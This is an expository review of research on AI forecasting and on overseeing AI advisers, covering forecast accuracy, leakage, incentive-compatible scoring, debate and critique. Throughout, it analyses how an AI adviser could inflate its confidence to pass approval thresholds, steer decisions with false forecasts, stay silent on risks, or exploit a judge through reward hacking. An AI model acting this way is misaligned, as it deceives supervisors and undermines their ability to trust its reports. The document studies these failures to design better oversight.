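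Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. This report is second-hand, but it fits the standings before the contest closed, when AI agents held first place and four other places in the top ten, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. That article, whose writer works with one of the competing AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. Luck plays a large part in who comes first, because a Cup has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants. The Pro comparison is better evidence, and it shows no clear difference between the two teams.

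These are averages over many kinds of question, and AI systems do badly on some of them. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts when growth was accelerating and might suddenly stop. Epidemics and financial bubbles behave this way, and sales of a fashionable product might too. A supervisor deciding whether to build a second factory during a sales boom should therefore be wary of trusting a forecast just because it came from the newest model.

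### How leaked answers and easy questions distort the record

Developers often test forecasters on events that have already happened so they don't have to wait for results. This test, called a backtest, works only if the system has no access to the answers. A model may have learned them in training, or it may find them in a web page updated after the event. Telling the model to ignore the answers doesn't solve the problem. One study cited in *AI forecasting in 2026* found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to do this and models that had no access to the answers.

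Even a small leak can change the result of a close comparison. AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 in a backtest, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, and its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of search results. If a system's true score were 0.111, but it found the answers to 3 in every 100 questions and scored a perfect 0 on those, its measured score would fall to 0.97 × 0.111 = 0.108, enough to produce the whole difference. This doesn't show that leaks caused AIA Forecaster's result, but the gap is too small to rule them out.

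In another backtest, on 177 Metaculus questions, the AI scored 0.0999 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. After the researchers recalibrated the AI's forecasts but not the crowd's, the AI scored 0.0934, slightly better than the crowd. An informal check on different questions didn't reproduce that result.

FutureSearch tries to prevent leaks by letting its systems search only stored copies of web pages from before the event. FutureSearch's *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* also had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7 because the model's training data came too close to the events. FutureSearch notes that a model trained on more recent news may know which topics to search for even if it doesn't know how anything turned out, a subtler advantage that is harder to remove.

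Easy questions can also distort the record by making a poor forecaster look good. Suppose two systems answer 100 questions, 80 of which are so easy that both score almost zero on them. On the other 20, the first system scores 0.15 and the second scores 0.25, which is what it would get by saying 50% every time. Their overall scores are 0.03 and 0.05, so both look excellent, even though the second is useless on the questions a supervisor would need help with. Before relying on a system, a supervisor should compare it with a simple rule on the same questions, such as predicting that nothing will change.

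### Predicting the results of experiments

Tests on experiments come closer to what a supervisor needs, because an experiment measures what an action caused.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how participants would respond to each version of a survey and used the difference between versions as its prediction of the effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. For unpublished studies, which GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90.

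That is far better than the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study of research ideas, but the tasks are very different. A survey experiment usually measures how people respond to a text, which a language model can also read. A product launch also depends on suppliers, rivals and many decisions that nobody has written down.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested a wider range of actions. She gave language models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments, then compared 3,068 forecast effects with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect, and more accurate than using the average effect from other papers. Predicting no effect had itself beaten professionals in three of the comparisons Bowen reanalysed, but those experiments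 were different, so Vivalt's result doesn't prove that AI would have beaten the same professionals.

Responses simulated by an LLM can look realistic but still give a wrong estimate of how a message affects people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared simulated and real responses to messages about subjects such as the scientific consensus on climate change. The simulation's errors varied widely between messages, and for some messages it got the direction of the effect wrong. The simulation also linked attitudes to behaviour more closely than people do. A manager who tested an advertisement this way might therefore overestimate how many of the customers who liked it would buy the product.

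*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test in which forecasters see two versions of a paper's summary, one genuine and one with the results changed, and have to pick the genuine one. Language models were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for 171 human experts. The models were right more often when they were more confident. But choosing between two written results is easier than working out what might happen, and BrainBench doesn't test how well forecasters predict the size of an effect.

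The closest evidence on judging an adviser's proposals comes from machine learning. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts and AI systems pairs of research ideas and asked which would do better on standard tests. On ideas about language processing, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results and able to search for papers was right 64.4% of the time. The 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Over all 1,585 pairs, the trained system was right 77% of the time. Models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. For this task, training on past results mattered more than general ability.

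On new, unpublished ideas, some of them written by AI, the trained system picked the better of two ideas 63.6% of the time. If predictions and results both follow bell curves, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between them. Si and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between reviewers' ratings of AI ideas and the ideas' later effectiveness, which corresponds to ranking only about 55% of pairs correctly. A tool with 64% accuracy would help a firm decide which of many ideas to try first. But it would still pick the worse of two ideas more than a third of the time, which is too often for a decision the firm can't reverse.

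### Does an AI assistant make people better forecasters?

The supervisor has to combine the tool's forecast with their own judgement. In the main trial of this, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024) gave 991 people forecasting questions and a language model to consult. One group's assistant had instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters, and another's had instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. A control group used an older, weaker model that didn't give probabilities.

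People with either of the newer assistants were 24–28% more accurate than the control group. The deliberately poor assistant helped about as much as the good one in the main analysis. One unusual question strongly affected this result. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%, but the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the data.

The assistant that reasoned badly may have helped because it still supplied relevant facts, or because its estimates were still closer than most people's first guesses. So a supervisor whose forecasts improve with a tool can't conclude that the tool reasons well, and might accept its advice just as readily on a question where its overconfidence does harm.

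The trial compared people with different assistants, so it doesn't show whether a person with an assistant beats the assistant alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments across many kinds of task and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The Metaculus results suggest something similar for forecasting. Pros can use language models in their research, but by 2026 their lead over bots working alone was too small to measure.

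A combination of the person's and the AI's forecasts can still be more accurate than either alone if they make different mistakes and the forecasts get the right weights. Suppose the supervisor's average squared error is 4, the AI's is 1, and their errors are unrelated. A simple average of the two forecasts has an error of (4 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.25, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI four-fifths of the weight reduces the error to (0.8² × 1) + (0.2² × 4) = 0.8, which is lower than the error of either forecast. In a test on prediction-market questions, AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than the market alone. A supervisor could improve an AI forecast in the same way if they know something that isn't in any document, such as that the sales director is about to resign, but probably not if they have only read the same reports as the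 AI.

### From "will it happen?" to "what if we do it?"

A price cut will affect a firm's sales, and it may also be a sign that the managers know of some trouble. A forecast of what happens if the firm cuts prices can mix the effect of the cut with the evidence of trouble.

Suppose there is an even chance that a rival is about to enter the market. The managers know whether this is true, but the forecaster doesn't. The firm's chance of meeting its sales target is as follows:

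| | Firm cuts its price | Firm keeps its price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rival about to enter | 40% | 20% |
| No rival | 90% | 80% |

Cutting the price helps in both situations, raising the average chance of meeting the target from 50% to 65%. But managers cut the price 80% of the time when a rival is coming and only 20% of the time when one isn't. Four-fifths of price cuts therefore happen when there is a rival, and managers who cut the price meet the target (0.8 × 40%) + (0.2 × 90%) = 50% of the time. Managers who don't cut it meet the target (0.2 × 20%) + (0.8 × 80%) = 68% of the time.

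A supervisor who compared those two forecasts would reject a price cut that would have helped. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Among many such firms, half of those that cut their prices would meet their targets, so a good Brier score wouldn't reveal the problem.

The same thing can happen with approval. If someone asks, "Will this plan succeed if the supervisor approves it?", the forecaster may give a high probability partly on the assumption that a careful supervisor approves only good plans. The supervisor may then approve the plan because of that probability, without doing the careful check that the forecast assumed.

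The remedy is to tell the forecaster everything that will influence the choice. If the managers reveal that a rival is coming, the forecaster compares 40% with 20% and correctly favours the cut. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a version in which an AI makes a separate forecast for every combination of relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which a machine could work through but a person could not. The facts must predate the decision, however. If the forecaster also held the number of customers fixed, its forecast would leave out the main way a price cut works.

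FutureSearch already sells the two kinds of forecast separately. Its guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, tells customers to use one tool for conditions in the outside world and another for choices they control, such as which supplier to pick. Labeling the tools this way doesn't guarantee that the model can distinguish the two. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found around late 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

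That improvement is hard to measure because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. The institute's researchers are trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it forward many times to see what the decision caused. They describe their causal questions as demonstrations, not a full test of how well forecasters predict a decision's effects. The game's world is also simple, and its computer opponents follow fixed rules, unlike real rivals.

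When two plans look about equally good, a firm can collect some evidence of its own by choosing between them with a coin toss and keeping the forecasts for both. The toss doesn't depend on outside factors such as a rival's actions, so over many such decisions the results show what each choice caused and whether the forecasts predicted it.

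## What makes an AI adviser report its predictions honestly?

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecaster has nothing else to gain from its forecast. An AI adviser that forecasts the results of its own plan often has something else to gain, because training may also reward it when the supervisor approves the plan. If the supervisor rejects the plan, nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

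### When approval is worth more than accuracy

Suppose an adviser estimates that its launch plan has a 60% chance of success, but the supervisor approves only plans with a forecast of at least 70%. Developers penalise the adviser for inaccuracy using the Brier score and reward it when a plan is approved. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reporting 70% raises this to 0.24 + (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.25. The adviser therefore scores better by exaggerating whenever the reward for approval is greater than 0.01.

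Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, give the general condition. The adviser gains by exaggerating if

B > (t − p)²

where B is the value of approval in Brier points, t is the supervisor's threshold and p is the adviser's belief. If B is 0.04 and the threshold is 70%, the adviser gains by reporting 70% for every plan with a chance of success between 50% and 70%.

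This calculation assumes that developers can score the forecast even if the supervisor rejects the plan. They can often do that for a coding problem, but a cancelled product has no sales to compare with the forecast. If developers don't score rejected plans, an adviser with nothing to gain from approval may understate its forecasts instead. For a plan with an 80% chance of success, an adviser that reports 80% faces an expected penalty of 0.16 if the plan goes ahead, but it faces no penalty if it reports 69% and the supervisor rejects the plan.

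People might want an adviser to always propose the most useful plan, report that plan's true chance of success, and never have a plan rejected. The "trilemma", proved by Lovén and colleagues, is that no adviser can do all three if some of the most useful plans have a chance of success below the threshold for approval. An adviser can propose the most useful plans honestly and accept some rejections, exaggerate their chances so that all of them are approved, or propose only safer plans that would be approved on an honest forecast.

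The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions, since a plan honestly forecast to have a 60% chance of success can't pass a 70% threshold. The result also depends on requiring each forecast to match that particular plan's chance of success. Ordinary calibration is easier to satisfy, because an adviser can give strong and weak plans the same forecast. If half of its plans have a 60% chance of success and half have a 90% chance, it can report 75% for all of them, remain calibrated, and pass the threshold every time.

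### Can a better approval rule remove the incentive?

According to the paper's summary, an adviser has a reason to report dishonestly under any "non-affine" reward for approval, meaning one that doesn't follow a straight line as the forecast rises. The appendix proves the stronger result that some dishonest report is better for the adviser than the truth whenever the reward for approval changes with the forecast, even along a straight line.

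Suppose the supervisor approves each plan with a probability equal to its forecast, and approval is again worth 0.04. An adviser that believes 60% chooses the report r that maximises

0.04r − (r − 0.6)²

which is 62%. The supervisor could correct for this, because the adviser adds the same two points to nearly every forecast. But the rule would approve a plan with a 30% chance of success about a third of the time. Only a fixed chance of approval keeps the forecasts honest, and then the supervisor isn't using them.

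A supervisor does better with a sharp approval threshold set above the standard they care about. Suppose they want plans with at least a 70% chance of success, and B, the adviser's benefit from approval, is 0.04. They should then require a forecast of 0.7 + √0.04 = 90%. Advisers will exaggerate to 90% for plans with a 70% to 90% chance of success, but for weaker plans the penalty for exaggerating exceeds the benefit of approval. The supervisor therefore approves the right plans, even though many of the forecasts are wrong.

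This works only if the supervisor knows how much approval is worth to the adviser and that value is the same for every plan. It fails if approval is worth too much, since at B = 0.16 even a required forecast of 100% would let through plans with a 60% chance of success. The supervisor also has to stick to the rule. A supervisor who sees a forecast of 80% may be tempted to approve the plan, and an adviser that learns to expect this will stop treating 90% as the threshold.

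Detecting the exaggeration from results is slow. By a conservative formula in the paper, about 600 results are enough to detect a ten-point exaggeration with a 5% risk of error in either direction.

Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate system make the forecast and rewarding it only for accuracy. The forecaster would need to know as much about the plan as the adviser does, because errors in its forecasts can lead supervisors to approve bad plans. A separate forecaster isn't rewarded for getting plans approved, but even one that aims only for accuracy can still have a reason to mislead.

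### How an accurate forecaster can steer a decision

In a decision market, people bet on what will happen under each option, and someone uses the resulting forecasts to choose one. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, credits the term to the economist Robin Hanson. The difficulty with these markets also arises when a firm asks one AI system to forecast the outcomes of several plans.

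Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has a 10% chance. A firm carries out the plan with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the firm picks A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the forecaster reports 0% for A and 10% for B, the firm picks B and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The forecaster gets a lower penalty by steering the firm to a plan with a 90% chance of failure, because B's outcome is easier to predict. The firm never tests the false forecast for A because it doesn't carry out A.

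Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem affects every scoring rule that treats success and failure symmetrically, such as the Brier score, when the decision-maker always takes the best-looking option. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen et al., 2014) shows that honest forecasts for every option require the decision-maker to choose at random, with some chance of picking each one.

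The firm might choose the better-looking plan 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, then divide the penalty by the chance of the choice it made. A penalty on the unlikely plan counts 20 times over (1 ÷ 0.05), which exactly offsets its rarity. The expected total is therefore the penalty for A plus the penalty for B, whichever one the forecaster makes look better:

| Forecasts | Expected penalty for A | Expected penalty for B | Total |
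|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest: A 60%, B 10% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| False: A 0%, B 10% | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

With honest forecasts, the lottery lowers the firm's average chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. A smaller lottery reduces this loss but makes the scores much noisier, since a 1% chance means multiplying a rare penalty by 100. The firm also has to carry out the worse plan when the lottery selects it. That might be acceptable for two versions of an advertisement, but a hospital can't give one patient in a hundred a treatment it expects to be fatal. Supervisors whose main concern is avoiding irreversible harm therefore can't use this method on the plans that worry them most.

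The method also assumes that the forecaster has no stake in which plan goes ahead. If it has one, Boutilier proposes a payment that offsets what it would gain or lose from the decision. For example, if approval is worth 0.04 to an adviser, developers could deduct 0.04 from its score whenever the supervisor approves. As with the raised threshold, they have to know how much approval is worth to the adviser.

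### What a supervisor can learn without a lottery

A firm that doesn't want to randomise can still ask which plan is best and how well that plan is likely to do. Lovén and colleagues cite a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) showing that when the forecasts determine the decision, a scoring rule can elicit honest reports only of the recommended action's expected value.

One way to do this for plans A and B is to give the adviser 1 point if the chosen plan succeeds, then subtract the Brier penalty. If it recommends a plan with chance p and reports r, its expected score is

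p − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² = p² − (r − p)²

The best report is again r = p, which gives a score of p², so the adviser scores higher by recommending the stronger plan. Recommending A scores 0.36, and B scores 0.01. If the firm could also do nothing, the points would have to reflect the firm's gains and losses, so that a bad plan scored less than no plan.

The supervisor has no assurance that predictions about the options the adviser didn't recommend are accurate. They learn that A has a 60% chance of success, but the adviser has no reason to be accurate about B beyond saying that it is worse. The rule also rewards measured success, which brings back the danger of reward hacking.

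A second forecaster can replace part of the lottery. In Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, so a forecaster no longer gains by steering the firm towards an easily predicted plan, which makes the task easier for its rivals too. Suppose one forecaster reports 0% for plan A and an honest rival reports 60%. If the firm trusts the higher forecast and picks A, the false forecast has an expected penalty of 0.60 and the honest one 0.24. The plan's outcome decides which forecaster wins, whereas in a debate between advisers a person decides by judging the arguments.

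Hudson shows that competition combined with limited randomisation can reward honesty about several options without giving every option a chance of being chosen. The firm could therefore leave the dangerous plans out of the lottery. But the competition needs a rival that would detect a false forecast, and two copies of the same model might make the same mistake.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists another known fix, which is to score forecasts on early evidence available for every plan. A firm could ask its adviser to forecast the results of a customer survey about both products, run the survey, and score both forecasts before choosing. This would reward honesty about the survey, so its value depends on how well the survey predicts sales.

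### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a supervisor asks, "Will we sell 10,000 units by December?" before deciding whether to launch a product. If the adviser reports 0%, the supervisor cancels the launch, the firm sells nothing, and the adviser gets a perfect Brier score. Asking about sales "if we launch" prevents this, but then a cancelled launch has no outcome to score.

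Even a conditional forecast can affect sales once other people see it. Retailers might order plenty of stock after a forecast of 90%, giving the product a 90% chance of success, but almost none after a forecast of 10%, giving it a 10% chance. Both forecasts would be accurate and have the same expected penalty of 0.09, so the scoring rule gives the adviser no reason to prefer the one that helps the firm.

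Scoring can even favour a forecast that differs from the chance of success it produces. Suppose that chance is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast. A forecast of 50% produces a 50% chance, so it is the only accurate one. Its expected penalty is 0.25. A forecast of 100% produces an 80% chance and an expected penalty of only 0.20, because the outcome has become easier to predict. A forecast of 0% produces a 20% chance and the same penalty. The firm can limit such effects by keeping the forecast from retailers, but the supervisor still has to see it to use it.

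### Why a supervisor might ignore an honest warning

An adviser can share its supervisor's goals completely and still fail to prevent a harmful action. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't see this and believes there is a 30% chance of a hazard.

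The action is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. To the operator, its expected value is (0.7 × 430) − (0.3 × 840) = 49, so she would let it go ahead. She would step in only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430 ÷ 1,270 = 34%.

The robot can ask for oversight, but asking leaves both it and the operator 100 worse off. If the operator doesn't treat the request as evidence of danger, she still believes the risk is 30% and trusts the robot. Asking then wouldn't prevent the accident, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

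The failure disappears if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then takes a request as a sign of a hazard and stops the action. The robot sees only a 50% chance that she minds accidents enough to do so, but the convention is still worth 0.3 × [(0.5 × 840) − 100] = 96 per proposal on average. Without it, the robot's knowledge is useless when the operator doesn't already suspect a problem, which is when she most needs it.

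Tong shows that the operator can also learn over time. In the warehouse, a hazardous grab drops the item or topples the stack 90% of the time, so one accident will usually reveal the problem, but that is too late if the accident is irreversible. It would be better to agree in advance what a warning means and keep warnings rare enough to be informative. A supervisor also has good reason to believe a warning from an adviser that gains from approval, because the warning goes against the adviser's own interest.

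For the same reason, such an adviser may keep quiet. In an example from *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont 2024), a broker could tell an investor that the best investment depends on exchange rates. This would raise the investor's expected payoff from 3 to 5 but lower the broker's from 2 to 1, so the broker says nothing. Piermont solves this by having the investor commit to the original choice unless the broker agrees to change it, so that revealing something new can't leave the broker worse off. A scoring rule that rewards honest answers to the supervisor's questions can't reward the adviser for raising a risk that nobody has thought to ask about.

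### Effort the supervisor can see

Advisers can also win approval by working on the parts of a plan that the supervisor can check. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models a government agency whose rules a court or another overseer can veto but not rewrite. The overseer sees some of the agency's work, such as its written record, but not all of its analysis.

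Suppose a rule's quality is √x + √y, where x is visible work and y is hidden work, and the work places a burden of (x + y)² ÷ 8 on the agency. Without oversight, the agency does 1 unit of each and produces a quality of 2. If the overseer approves only rules with at least 2 units of visible work, the agency does those 2 units but cuts its hidden work to about 0.59 units, because each extra unit of work adds more burden than the last. Quality rises to 2.19, but the same total work divided evenly would have produced 2.28.

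The veto therefore improves the rule but makes the agency's work less efficient. It can also stop a useful rule. In this example, the agency's net payoff falls from 1.50 to 1.34. If the agency values the existing situation at 1.40, it will abandon the rule, even though splitting the same work evenly would have given it 1.44 and the overseer a better rule.

An AI adviser doesn't gain leisure by doing less work, but it usually has limited time or computing power. If its supervisor approves plans with long lists of sources and detailed sales charts, training may teach it to spend its effort on those rather than on checking whether the supplier can deliver. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson find that an agency has no reason to hide its work from its overseer, because it would benefit if the overseer could see more of it. They therefore favour improving the overseer's expertise and making disclosure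 easier over requiring it. Their conclusion depends on both sides wanting better rules, so it may not apply to an adviser that benefits from getting a bad plan approved.

### Do trained models behave like these advisers?

The scoring results and the trilemma assume an adviser that chooses the report with the highest expected reward. The veto model's agency also cares about quality, and Tong's robot has the same goal as its operator, but both still choose the best action given how the other side will respond.

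A language model doesn't have to make this calculation. Lovén and colleagues say their model describes the behaviour that training rewards, not what the system is thinking. Training might also fail to produce that behaviour. An adviser that moves from an honest 60% to 61% loses accuracy without gaining approval, so a training method that makes only small changes could leave it at 60%. If the adviser tries a wide range of forecasts during training, some will reach 70%, and the reward for approval will reinforce them.

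The usual methods of training chatbots on human preferences don't include a scoring rule for stated confidence. Lovén and colleagues attribute chatbots' overconfidence to raters who prefer answers that sound sure. The trilemma applies once developers reward both accurate forecasts and approval.

The researchers tested the idea with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks. The model wrote up to 32 answers to each task, and they measured its confidence by the probability it gave to the words in each answer. A formula then picked the answer with the best combination of Brier score and a bonus for passing a confidence threshold. With no bonus, picking from 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty compared with taking one. The largest bonus made the penalty 41% higher than picking with no bonus.

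The chosen answers also clustered just above the threshold. On tasks where the model was usually right less than 70% of the time, 66% of the chosen answers had a confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% when the researchers took a single answer. Two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B, showed the same effects.

This confirms that the combined reward favours exaggerated confidence, but does not show that a model would learn to exaggerate. The researchers made the choices with a formula that had access to the correct answers, and they did not train the models. Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment is better evidence that training can teach a model to shape its reports for reward, although those reports were summaries rather than probabilities. A direct test would train an adviser on both accuracy and approval, then check whether its forecasts cluster just above the supervisor's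 threshold.

Lovén and colleagues first asked Qwen to state its confidence in words. It stated 100% confidence in 93% of the chosen answers and 95% in the rest, whether or not they were correct. A supervisor who required a stated confidence of at least 70% would have approved all of these answers.

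## Do critiques, debates and explanations help people judge advice?

A supervisor who can't rely on an adviser's stated confidence can look at its reasons instead. An adviser proposing a product launch might explain why it expects the product to sell, which helps if bad plans are harder to justify than good ones. A second model might write a critique pointing out that the sales report leaves out returns. This helps if flaws are easier to check than to find. Or two models might debate the launch, which helps if each can expose the other's false claims.

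The supervisor may have no more reason to trust these models than to trust the adviser. Researchers therefore test whether people who get this help reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

### Advisor games and the origins of debate

In *Advisor games*, Christiano suggests that understanding why a decision is good means being able to tell good decisions from bad ones by looking at explanations, without trying each decision out. By this standard, a computer vision program is understandable if it can convince a blind person that its output is correct.

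He turns this into a game with two advisers and a human judge. A friendly adviser wants the judge to do well, while an adversarial one wants the judge to do badly. Each recommends a decision, such as a medical diagnosis. The judge doesn't know which adviser is which but can question both before choosing a recommendation. A good strategy for the judge and the friendly adviser has to work whatever the adversary does.

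Christiano found that the judge can win the game without understanding any of the diagnoses, which is a serious flaw. Suppose the friendly adviser uses a program that has diagnosed patients accurately in the past. If the advisers disagree about the program's output, the judge can ask each what the program computed halfway through. Their answers show which half contains the disagreement, and the judge can then divide that half in the same way. For a program with a million steps, the judge needs about 20 questions (2²⁰ is just over a million) to find a single disputed step, which the judge can check directly.

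The judge now knows which adviser ran the program correctly but still trusts the program, and the game was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. If the program fails on a new disease, the judge will accept the wrong diagnosis. Christiano suggests several fixes, such as not telling the judge how well different programs have performed, but finds none of them very satisfactory.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge, each trying only to win. In one example, the first system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the second recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can't compare every possible holiday but can check how long a passport takes. The proposal depends on the assumption that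 it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied which parts of an explanation help people. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict on each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority vote of people working without it was correct for 80.6%.

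People were more accurate than the AI, however, on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (71.3% compared with 60.5%). Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. Researchers call it human–AI complementarity when a combination of people and AI does better than either alone.

The researchers then tried nine ways of showing the AI's work to people, with about 72 people in each group. Only one significantly improved accuracy on the 280 hard sentences. People who saw search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help.

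A full explanation with a verdict had a larger effect, both good and bad. When the AI was right, people who saw the explanation were right 86% of the time, more often than they were alone. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than they did alone, a problem called overreliance (accepting AI advice that is wrong). Quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

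When people judged the hard sentences with the help of evidence, the whole system's accuracy rose to 91.3%. But as the pool of raters gained practice, their unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, the quotes no longer helped on the hard sentences, and the fullest explanation made people less accurate. A firm that tests a tool on new supervisors would need to test it again once they have more experience.

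A broader study also found that people who had AI help corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about whether an AI system was lying or acting safely. One tool showed people three possible answers with a short reason for each. Another split the question into smaller ones and suggested answers to most of them.

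The most common answer among three people was correct 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the first tool and 64.5% with the second. These averages are similar, but people got different questions right with the tools. When the AI was wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the first tool and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the second. The AI used for the first tool got about 35 of every 100 questions wrong. People answered about 13 of those correctly on their own, but only about 7 with the tool.

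The study doesn't establish that the tools caused this difference, though it is what one would expect if people adopted the AI's mistakes. The results also show how much independent human judgement could improve accuracy. The AI alone was right 65.3% of the time, and choosing the right source whenever either the AI or the people had the correct answer would have raised this to 78.0%. None of the methods Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between them achieved this consistently.

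### Critiques from a second model

Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people who read AI-written critiques noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, found more mistakes than individual people did. But Jain and colleagues point out that people working with CriticGPT didn't outperform the model alone.

A critic's objection is weak evidence against a plan until the supervisor checks it, because a capable critic can find something wrong with almost any plan. Suppose a critic raises a serious-sounding objection to 90% of bad launch plans and 60% of good ones. If half of all plans are bad, an objection raises the chance that a plan is bad from 50% to only 60% (0.45 ÷ 0.75). A supervisor who rejected every plan with an objection would reject 90% of the bad plans but also 60% of the good ones.

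Critiques can also make approval a better training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. If six verdicts favoured the solver, it scored 0.75 and the critic scored 0.25.

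Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. With a critic, accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Slower learning may explain part of the judge's longer reliability, since the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for training with a critic.

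The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions. Their judge was an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show whether long critiques would mislead people too.

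### Debate compared with a single persuader

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate worked better than a single persuader when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In that setup, a lying debater's opponent could quote the passage that proved the lie wrong.

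More recent experiments test whether debate can change people's minds on subjects where they already have views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims were true, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI persuader arguing for a randomly chosen side, and then judged the claims again.

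People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 sessions with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 sessions with a single persuader. Debate's advantage was 15 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the advantage among sceptics could be due to chance. People's confidence was also more accurate after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after a single persuader (lower is better). People who heard a single persuader would have scored better, at 0.25, by always answering 50%.

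This comparison makes a single adviser look worse than it usually would be, because the persuader was wrong half the time. In the detailed results, people reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the persuader was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, their accuracy would be (0.75 × 84%) + (0.25 × 37%) = 72%, slightly higher than with debate.

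Debate could still be the better choice when accepting bad advice would be disastrous. People rejected the single persuader's wrong claims 37% of the time and its right ones 16% of the time. If debate is equally accurate whichever side is right, people using it would reject wrong claims about 70% of the time and right ones about 30% of the time, nearly double both rates.

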